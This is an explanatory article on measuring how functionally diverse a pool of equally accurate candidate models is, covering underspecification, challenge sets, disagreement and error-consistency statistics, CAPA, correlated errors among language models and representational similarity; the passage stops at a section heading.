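# Measuring how functionally diverse a pool of candidate models is

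## Why models with the same test score can behave differently

A machine-learning model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by fitting labelled examples. Developers usually judge the model on a test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training. Data from that source are called in-distribution. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Running one pipeline (the same code, data and settings) with ten seeds therefore produces ten different models, often with nearly equal test scores. A candidate pool is a set of models trained for one task, with nearly equal test scores, from which someone has to choose one. Its functional diversity is the degree to which its members give different outputs for the same inputs.

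The choice matters because of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, changing only the random seed. The six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a corpus of recordings by volunteers. The seed with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect training mainly through the order of the data and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Disabling dropout removed at most about a fifth of the variation between seeds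 on the fairness measures they tested, so data order is the likelier source, although they did not control every source of randomness in the hardware. A version of the model with a decoder four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified if it could return many distinct predictors with equivalent performance on held-out in-distribution data. Let R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] be the expected loss of a predictor f on inputs X and labels Y from the training distribution. The pipeline searches for an f with low R(f), then checks it on a test set from the same distribution. If many predictors have nearly minimal R, neither step can distinguish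 them, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the pipeline returns. This is harmless if those predictors also behave alike on other data.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The number of infected people I changes at the rate βIS/N − I/D, where β is the transmission rate, D the average number of days a person stays infectious, S the number of people still susceptible and N the population. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference, not β and D separately. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the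 second predicts a peak under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the arbitrary starting value they chose for D.

Models with similar test scores also behave differently on real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. The models differed in which variant represented each cluster of near-duplicates. They did about equally well on British test subjects, but their scores varied far more on subjects outside that group, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

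Statisticians have a related term, the Rashomon set. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines it as every model whose expected loss lies within a small margin ε of the best. Nobody can list the full set for a neural network, so researchers work with a sample, such as a candidate pool. Retraining with new seeds covers only a small part of the set, so the differences it reveals are a conservative estimate of how much behavior can vary under the same pipeline. These differences can have serious consequences for individuals even without distribution shift. Some patients receive a prediction that an equally accurate model would have reversed, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that picking the "best" model by test accuracy is effectively arbitrary for them.

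### When every candidate has the same fault

A model can also fail after a distribution shift for reasons unrelated to its random seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors drew around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks were informative about the diagnosis, so the most accurate in-distribution predictor had to use them, and a retrained model would probably depend on them too. They call this a structural failure. It makes all candidates get worse together, whereas underspecification makes their behavior diverge.

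The models in a pool can all rely on the same wrong cue even when the training data do not favour it. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. In the training data, each block alone was enough to predict the label. The paper then tested them on images in which all blocks but one were randomised. In five repetitions with 32 seeds each, every network used the digit and stayed at chance, 50%, on the other three blocks. The networks could have learned those blocks, because when a penalty forced the 32 models to rely on different features, the best of them reached 82% on the house numbers, 69% on the clothing and 61% on the photographs.

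The task was therefore underspecified, yet the pool had no diversity. Teney and colleagues favour the explanation that standard networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit the simplest pattern that predicts the label. A later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), links this bias to the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit of a network, and finds that changing it can lead a network to learn different image features. Close agreement within a pool is therefore not evidence that its models have learned the right thing.

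Models that agree on test inputs may also behave alike elsewhere. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports on 50 networks trained on a problem from number theory. Their weights were far apart, but any two networks gave the same answer on at least 98.8% of test inputs, and the average across pairs was 99.2%. The authors conclude that all 50 compute effectively the same function.

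### Challenge sets

To find out which situation holds, one needs inputs on which the possible behaviours differ. A challenge set, or stress test, is a set of labelled inputs built or chosen to reveal a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and applied work such as the prostate-cancer study *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) has adopted this division.

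A stratified set is an ordinary test set divided into subgroups so that scores can be compared across them. D'Amour and colleagues divided a dermatology test set by skin type and used it to compare ten models that differed only in the random starting weights of their fine-tuning layers. The models' accuracy varied more on some skin types than on the whole test set. But the subgroups are small, and scores on small samples vary more by chance. A permutation test, which reshuffles the skin-type labels to estimate how much variation chance alone would produce, suggested a systematic difference for skin type IV (p = 0.03) but not for type II (p = 0.29).

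A shifted test set comes from a new distribution. The tester may corrupt existing images, e.g. with simulated snow, or collect new data in a different way. ObjectNet, for example, contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and configurations. Networks that differ only in their seed disagree on about half of its images, compared with 16% of the images in ImageNet, the standard photograph collection they were trained on. In medicine, the shift may simply be a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

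Contrastive sets test a model on individual inputs by making matched edits and checking whether the output changes when it should not. One set pairs sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man and a woman. A model that scores sentence similarity should score the doctor sentence as equally similar to both, and any gap measures how strongly the model associates the profession with one gender. An average score over a shifted set could easily hide this pattern.

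All three kinds need somebody to suspect the behaviour first. There is some work on making the search systematic. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that would decide between two given candidates.

### Averaging candidates and choosing one

People measure diversity for two purposes. One is to build an ensemble, which combines several models by averaging their outputs or by majority vote, and benefits when their errors do not coincide. The other is to train many models and then pick one. Teney and colleagues had this second aim, and they are unusually explicit about the difference. Much of the literature on diversity developed around ensembles, and its measures do not necessarily apply to picking a single model.

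The case for averaging rests on an identity from 1994, the ambiguity decomposition, which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, take as their starting point. Let m models give predictions q₁, …, qₘ for an input whose true value is y, and let q̄ be their mean. Then

(q̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)².

When an ensemble takes the unweighted mean of its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread around that mean. Suppose the truth is 10. Models that predict 8 and 12 each have a squared error of 4, their spread is also 4, and their average is exactly right. If both predict 12, the spread is zero and averaging gains nothing. Wood and colleagues extend this result to other losses, writing the ensemble's error as average bias plus average variance minus diversity. For majority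 votes scored as right or wrong, however, the effect of diversity depends on the labels, and disagreement can increase the error. They also warn against maximising diversity for its own sake, because a change that increases it may also increase the other terms.

When models make the same errors, an ensemble can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. These models had different scores, so the gap between the vote and the best model would be smaller in a pool of candidates with similar scores. Training with a new seed may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates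 Evidence* (2026) examined language models that grade other models' answers. Two graders that came from the same base model and differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models.

Choosing one model helps only if some candidates are better than others on the data where the chosen one will be used. Often they are not, when that data comes from the same distribution as the training data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their test accuracies spanned 1.4 percentage points. But when he split the test set in half, the top quarter of networks on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. An error on one image had almost no bearing on a network's errors on other images. For example, 36.2% of the networks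 got a certain image right, 60.7% got another right, and 21.8% got both, which is almost exactly the product of the two rates. The differences in total score were therefore mostly noise from a finite test set.

When errors are scattered like this, averaging the models' predictions can improve accuracy. In a variant of the experiment without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), single networks averaged about 87.5% accuracy and a large ensemble reached 91.2%. But a high rate of disagreement in a pool like Jordan's is not a reason to prefer any one model in it.

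Accuracy spread is the quantity that matters for choosing between candidates. It is how much their accuracy on a given distribution varies, excluding noise from the finite test set. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that the spread had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points in-distribution and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. The best and worst of 50 such runs will typically differ by more than one percentage point on the drawings. It is unknown why the spread grows with distribution shift.

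Increasing diversity can improve the best model in a pool without improving the ensemble. Teney and colleagues trained 64 models on cartoons, photographs and sketches and tested them on art paintings. When the models differed only in their random seeds, the average model scored 84.5%, the ensemble 84.6% and the best model 85.7%. With a diversity penalty, the ensemble stayed at 84.6%, while the best model rose to 86.8%. They identified the best model from the test results themselves, so 86.8% is an upper limit on what selecting one model could achieve. An in-distribution validation set can't identify the best model, because the candidates all perform similarly on it. On another dataset, of people's activities photographed in unfamiliar places, the penalty also improved the ensemble, but they caution that this is not a general benefit.

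A measure suited to ensembles can therefore mislead someone who has to choose one model to deploy. Two classifiers that each err on 10% of inputs, and never on the same ones, disagree on 20% of inputs. This makes them excellent for averaging, but if the same holds after a shift, it makes no difference which one is deployed. In contrast, suppose one bird classifier uses the bird's shape and another uses the blue sky behind it. They may almost never disagree on photographs like those in the training set, but only the classifier that uses shape still works on birds in a forest.

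### Three families of measure

The simplest measures record how often and in what way candidates' predictions differ on the same inputs. They need only outputs, so they also work for models that a company offers without releasing the weights, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out.

Another family, representational measures, compares networks by their internal activations. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the activations of one layer over a fixed set of inputs form a representation, in effect a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The readout, the final layer or layers, turns that representation into a prediction. Representational measures score how similar two such tables are, usually ignoring meaningless differences such as the order of the units.

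The remaining family scores each candidate on challenge sets and compares the resulting profiles.

In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that one cannot in general expect measures of models' outputs to correlate with measures of their representations. High agreement on predictions may just mean that the inputs were easy. A measure is useful for choosing a model if it responds to differences that change behaviour after a distribution shift and ignores those that do not.

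A diversity measure can report differences that don't affect behaviour, or miss differences that do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) released language models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined the smallest of these models. The seeds learned to resolve ambiguous words along very similar paths, but the attention heads that mattered most for this (components that move information between words) sat in different layers. A measure that reported a large difference there would be correct about the mechanism but, for that behaviour, irrelevant to choosing between the models. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) shows how a measure could make the opposite error. It studied image classifiers trained to withstand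 small malicious alterations of their inputs, and found pairs with highly similar representations that still made different predictions. On three measures of overall similarity, the representations were even more alike on the inputs where the predictions differed. The remaining suspected cause was the readout, which a comparison of representations leaves out.

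## Measuring how often candidates' predictions differ

The simplest measure of how two candidates' outputs differ is the disagreement rate:

d(A, B) = (number of inputs on which A and B predict different classes) / (number of inputs).

The disagreement rate requires only the models' predictions, so it works on unlabelled data. Because it compares final outputs, it also includes the effect of the readout. Klabunde and colleagues note that other papers call the same quantity churn or jitter.

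### The accuracy gap cannot exceed the disagreement rate

Where A and B give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs add equally to both accuracies. Any gap must come from the inputs on which they differ. Writing P for the share of inputs,

acc(A) − acc(B) = P(A right, B wrong) − P(A wrong, B right).

Both terms on the right count disagreements, so their sum is at most d. It follows that

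|acc(A) − acc(B)| ≤ d(A, B).

If two candidates disagree on 1% of the unlabelled scans from a new hospital, their accuracies on those scans differ by at most one percentage point, whatever the correct diagnoses are. Choosing the better one would therefore improve accuracy very little, though both may be inaccurate.

Two models that rarely disagree must have similar accuracy, but two that often disagree may also be equally accurate. If two models disagree on 24% of inputs in a two-class task, the gap in their accuracy is 24 percentage points if one model is right every time they differ, and zero if each is right half the time. Measuring the gap requires labels only for the inputs on which the models disagree, because the rest cannot affect it.

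The bound applies only to the data on which disagreement was measured, so low disagreement on the in-distribution test set guarantees nothing after a distribution shift. Models can also disagree often on a subgroup even when their overall disagreement is low. If a group makes up 2% of the inputs, an overall disagreement rate of 1% could mean that the models differ on half of that group. The measured rate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. Even if two models agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, their true disagreement rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

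### Disagreement depends on accuracy

Models that make few errors can't disagree often. Two models that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of inputs, while two that are each 60% accurate can differ on up to 80%. A rise in disagreement after a shift may therefore mean only that both models are making more errors.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, adjusted for this by dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate of one of the two models. They used the adjusted rate to compare networks trained separately from different random starting weights with variants of a single trained network, made for instance by shifting its weights in a random direction or switching off some of its units. They plotted each network by its accuracy and its adjusted disagreement with a reference network.

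Two curves on the plots help to interpret the points. The upper one assumes that a network's errors are unrelated to the reference's. With C classes, a reference accuracy of a* and a network accuracy of a, the expected disagreement is

d = a*(1 − a) + (1 − a*)a + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

The first two terms cover inputs that exactly one network classifies correctly, and the third covers inputs for which the networks predict different wrong classes. For ten classes and two networks that are each 90% accurate, this gives a disagreement of 18.9%, or 1.89 when divided by the 10% error rate.

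The lower curve describes a noisy copy, which repeats the reference's predictions but changes a random share of them. It disagrees with the reference on a fraction d = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1) of inputs, where C is the number of classes, a* is the reference's accuracy and a is the copy's. With ten classes, a noisy copy that is 80% accurate disagrees with its 90% accurate reference on 11.25% of inputs, although it has learned nothing new. A pool can therefore look diverse only because some of its members are less accurate.

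Fort and colleagues found that the variants of one network gained diversity mainly by losing accuracy. Separately trained networks combined the two better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though they stayed below the upper curve. They also repeated training runs with the same starting weights and data order. The repeated runs gave slightly different predictions on graphics processors but identical ones on Google's TPU chips. Researchers can therefore measure how much disagreement comes from the hardware alone with one extra run of the same seed.

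### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, took a different approach, which they developed to compare image classifiers with people. They ask whether two models are right and wrong on the same inputs more often than their accuracies would produce by chance. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be

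c_exp = acc(A) · acc(B) + (1 − acc(A)) · (1 − acc(B)).

Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the models' errors overlap as much as expected by chance, 1 means the models err on exactly the same inputs, and a negative value means less overlap than chance. The calculation requires labels.

If two models on a two-class task are each 90% accurate, they might disagree on 9% of inputs. With two classes, the models agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so c_obs is 0.91. The value expected by chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. If both models are 60% accurate after a shift and disagree on 24% of inputs, c_obs falls to 0.76 and the value expected by chance falls to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so κ is still 0.24/0.48 = 0.5.

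| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% |
| Disagreement rate | 9% | 24% |
| Disagreement divided by error rate | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the shift, raw disagreement is higher, which would suggest the models have become less alike, but Fort and colleagues' ratio is lower, which would suggest the opposite. Error consistency, κ, has not changed. For two models with the same accuracy a in a two-class task, independent errors would produce disagreement on a share 2a(1 − a) of inputs, and κ equals 1 − d/(2a(1 − a)), where d is the observed disagreement rate. The expected disagreement was 18% before the shift and 48% after it, and the observed rate was half of that both times, so κ stayed at 0.5. Raw disagreement rose only because accuracy fell, and the ratio fell because its chance level, 2a, went from 1.8 to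 1.2.

Error consistency, κ, cannot reach 1 when two candidates differ in accuracy. Suppose that after a shift one candidate is 90% accurate and the other 60%. Even if the better model errs only where the worse one does, they differ in correctness on 30% of inputs, and κ is only 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. This low value reflects the accuracy gap, which someone choosing a model wants to know about, but κ alone does not show whether there is a gap or which model is more accurate.

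Small test sets make κ unstable, especially when accuracy is high. Some of Geirhos and colleagues' experiments used only 160 images. Two models that are each 90% accurate would share 1.6 errors by chance on a set that size, and one more or one fewer shared error changes κ by about 0.07. Geirhos and colleagues simulate independent models to estimate how far κ can be from zero by chance, because the confidence interval often used with κ is wrong.

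A high κ also does not prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps. Differences in difficulty between inputs are also enough to raise κ. Suppose every model gets the same 80% of a two-class test set right and guesses on the remaining 20%. Each model is then 90% accurate, two models disagree on 10% of inputs, and κ is 0.44, even though their guesses are independent. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks were similar, in that their individual errors were mostly luck.

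The formula for κ comes from Cohen's kappa, a much older statistic for agreement between human raters. Cohen's version uses the predicted classes and needs no labels, but it corrects only for the agreement expected from how often each model predicts each class. With ten equally common classes, two 90% accurate models with independent errors would have a Cohen's kappa of about 0.79 and an error consistency of 0. Papers that report "kappa" may mean either statistic.

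### Comparing probabilities

Most classifiers produce a probability for each class and predict the class with the highest one. Measuring how often predictions differ ignores how much the probabilities differ. Two models that give a pair of classes probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) disagree, even though their probabilities are almost identical. A model that is nearly certain, with (0.99, 0.01), agrees with one that is close to guessing, with (0.51, 0.49), because both predict the first class.

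Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full distributions. Let p and q be the two models' probabilities for an input and m their average. The divergence is

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/m(c)),

with the sum running over the classes c, and the score for a pair of models is the mean over all inputs. With natural logarithms it is 0.0002 for the first pair above and 0.19 for the second. It needs probabilities but no labels.

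Fort and colleagues computed a version of this divergence for groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes the networks had learned. The score was 0.384 for separately trained networks and 0.153 for snapshots from a single training run. The separately trained networks also differed most on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the gap widened as the corruption became more severe. But like raw disagreement, the divergence depends on accuracy, since two accurate models both put most of their probability on the right answer. It also includes differences in confidence that don't change the prediction, which are irrelevant if the user sees only the top answer.

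In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues combine probabilities with a correction for accuracy. They call their measure CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, and designed it for multiple-choice questions. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as an agreement, and CAPA does not. Its observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

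c_obs = average over questions of Σ p(o) · q(o), summed over the options o.

For the chance level, let p̄ and q̄ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. CAPA assumes that independent models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so that

c_exp = p̄ · q̄ + (1 − p̄)(1 − q̄) · (average of 1/(number of options − 1)).

The final score is again (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). Goel and colleagues illustrate it with two questions that have two options each. One model assigns the options probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on question 1 and (0.8, 0.2) on question 2, and the other assigns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4). The correct answer is the first option on question 1 and the second option on question 2. Observed agreement is 0.61, each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, and c_exp is 0.505, so CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency is 1, because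 both models get question 1 right and question 2 wrong.

Even identical models can have a low CAPA score. Suppose two copies of one model assign a probability of 0.8 to the correct option and 0.2 to the wrong one on every question. Their observed agreement and the chance level are both 0.68, so CAPA is 0. Only confident models can score close to 1, so it helps to compute each model's score with itself before interpreting the scores between models.

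| Measure | What it needs | Corrects for accuracy | Separates different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Predictions | No | Yes |
| Disagreement divided by error rate | Predictions and labels | Partly | Yes |
| Error consistency | Predictions and labels | Yes | No |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities | No | Yes |
| CAPA | Probabilities and labels | Yes | Yes |

If a company does not release a model's probabilities, CAPA can work with predictions alone by giving the chosen option a probability of 1. In a two-class task, this version equals error consistency.

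### From pairs to a pool

Each of these measures compares two models, but a pool of ten has 45 pairs. The usual summary is the mean over all pairs, which can hide the structure of the pool.

Suppose the ten candidates form two clusters of five. Models in the same cluster disagree on 1% of inputs, and models in different clusters on 19%. There are 20 pairs within clusters and 25 between them, so the mean disagreement is (20 × 1 + 25 × 19)/45 = 11%. A pool in which every pair disagrees on 11% of inputs has the same mean but may offer ten real choices, while the clustered pool offers only two. If the disagreement was measured on the shifted data, the gap bound implies that accuracies within each cluster differ by at most one percentage point, so a tester can examine one model from each cluster and ignore the rest.

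A lone outlier is even easier to miss. If each pair among nine models disagrees on 1% of inputs, and a tenth model disagrees with each of them on 19%, the mean across all pairs is only 4.6%, even though the tenth may be the only candidate that relies on a different cue.

The minimum disagreement rate over pairs shows whether the pool contains near-duplicates. The maximum, which Klabunde and colleagues list as "discrepancy", is an upper bound on the difference in accuracy between the best and worst candidates. They also describe "ambiguity", the share of inputs on which at least two models in the pool disagree. It can be much larger than any pairwise rate. If ten models each depart from the common answer on a different 1% of inputs, every pair disagrees on 2%, but ambiguity is 10%. Ambiguity never decreases as models join the pool, so it is not comparable between pools of different sizes.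 Identifying clusters requires the full table of pairwise rates, sorted so that similar models are adjacent.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim convert correlated errors into an effective number of models. For n models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For two equally accurate models, this correlation equals the error consistency κ. Their main set of ten judges (language models that pick the better of two answers) consisted of five models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding a judge that differed from an existing one only in its training seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. If ten judges form two clusters of five, with identical errors within each cluster and uncorrelated errors between clusters,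 the formula gives an effective number of exactly 2.

The number measures how much independent evidence a set of votes contains, which matters more for averaging than for choosing. It also has the same weakness as the mean. Hossain and colleagues show that when a new source of error affects only a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

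### Sampled and free-form answers

Differences are harder to count for language models because they usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, so the same model may answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose model A gives answer o with probability p(o), and model B gives it with probability q(o). Two independent answers from A differ with probability 1 − Σ p(o)², while independent answers from A and B differ with probability 1 − Σ p(o)q(o). Subtracting the average of the two models' rates of differing from themselves from this second probability leaves an excess of ½ Σ (p(o) − q(o))², which is zero only if the distributions are the same. For example, if two models both answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, their answers differ 32% of the time, but so do two answers from either model, so the excess is zero. If the second model instead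 answers "yes" 20% of the time, the models' answers differ 68% of the time and the excess is 36 percentage points.

Estimating this baseline requires several answers per question, drawn independently with the same prompt. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable pattern linking one model's errors on different questions when he drew the answers independently, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for 15 small models that estimated numerical quantities. The errors of a model's repeated answers correlated at up to 0.65 because some runs used different versions of the prompt. Correcting for the run reduced the correlations to between −0.010 and 0.032.

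Another baseline is how much a model's predictions change when it is retrained. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a different random subset of the training data changed about 11% of its predictions on two-class tasks. Disagreement of that size between two fine-tuned candidates is therefore not evidence that they have learned different things.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can correlate the models' errors, taking into account whether each answer was too high or too low. *Shared Item-Level Error* averaged each model's errors on each question and found a mean correlation of 0.83 between pairs of different models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and calculations less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an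 average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Free-text answers are harder to compare. If a question has a short correct answer, one can count exact matches, and Goel and colleagues give a version of CAPA for this case. The chance level of agreement is then the product of the two models' accuracies, because independent models would almost never produce the same wrong string. There is no such standard for open-ended text. A common approach uses a separate model to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between the lists.

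Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether such distances predict shared errors. They collected 50 responses per prompt from each of 38 models, using 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how far apart responses were in meaning, and also how much better two responses compress together than separately, since texts with common patterns compress well together. They then corrected this compression distance for the mix of characters by repeating the calculation with the characters shuffled.

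They wanted to predict shared failure, which they measured on ten other benchmarks, with each model answering every question five times. Among all pairings of two models' answers in which at least one was wrong, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for chance. They consider CAPA unsuitable for this because it also counts agreement on correct answers. Distance in meaning had almost no relation to shared failure, which was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant. With the corrected compression distance, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant.

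The effect is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning. The correlation was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten individual benchmarks. Without the shuffling correction, greater compression distance was associated with slightly more shared failure. The 38 models also differed from one another far more than retrained copies would. Questions with checkable answers remain a safer way to compare models in a candidate pool.

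### Do more capable models make more similar errors?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They compared 130 models from a public leaderboard on two multiple-choice sets, 11,828 exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro and 23 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with the other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the reasoning tasks.

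Because CAPA tends to be higher for confident models, growing confidence alone could have produced this trend. But the version of CAPA that ignores probabilities also rose, as did error consistency. Jensen–Shannon divergence showed no clear trend. CAPA rose more steeply among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. For example, the CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. The paper suggests that developers may be using similar instruction data.

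Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This rate averaged 0.60 across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 0.33, and 0.42 across 349 models on another, where random choice would give 0.13. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture.

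Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

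Correcting for question difficulty can still hide what the models have in common, because difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they analysed only the 40 random forests (models built from many decision trees), the forests seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared once they added other kinds of model to the analysis. A pool of retrained candidates is about as uniform as a set of models can be, so a difficulty correction estimated from the pool would hide most of what its members have in common.

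One remedy is to measure difficulty with other models, as Hossain and colleagues did for six leading commercial judges using the answers of weaker open-weight models. Correcting for difficulty barely changed the six judges' average error correlation on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The corrected correlation is better evidence of shared errors than raw agreement, although difficulty for weak models is not quite the same as difficulty for strong ones. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91% to 93% accurate on the first dataset and had an average error correlation of 0.56. The five open-weight models, given the same style of prompt, averaged 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.20.

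The format of a test can also make models seem more similar than they are. Ali analysed 24 models and found that the strongest shared pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended largely on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. When he counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, the remaining pattern was barely distinguishable from chance.

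## Measuring how similar candidates' internal representations are

Representational measures can separate two models whose predictions never differ. They need no labels, but they do require access to the models' activations.

### From inputs to a score

The tester first picks n inputs and one layer in each model, then runs the inputs through both models and records those layers' activations. Model A's activations form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and model B's form a matrix Y with n rows and q columns. Row i of both matrices comes from input i. If a layer produces a grid of activations for each input, as convolutional layers in image models do, the tester flattens each grid into one row.

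The columns do not correspond in this way, because training with another seed may put a similar feature in a different unit or spread it over many units. Subtracting X from Y would therefore be meaningless, and a measure has to treat some matrices as equivalent even though their entries differ. Klabunde and colleagues list the transformations that measures usually ignore. The simplest is reordering the units. A rotation mixes the units but preserves all distances and angles between the inputs' activations. Scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map replaces the units with weighted sums from which one could recover the originals. Rotation and scaling are special cases of this, but an invertible linear map can also change both distances and angles, for example by stretching only one direction of activity a thousandfold. Most measures also ignore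 a constant added to a unit, because the tester first subtracts each column's mean. The formulas below assume this step.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear transformation of the activations. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo any such transformation. If that layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, and X changes to XA, then replacing W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) reply that training depends on scale, and that activations vary most along similar directions in networks trained from different starting weights. A measure that ignores how much the activations vary along each direction therefore discards something the networks have in common.

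A similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps provably fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Such a map can then turn any full-rank activation matrix into any other, so the measure gives every pair of models the same score. For a layer with 2,048 units, the tester needs well over 2,048 inputs to get a meaningful score.

### Four measures

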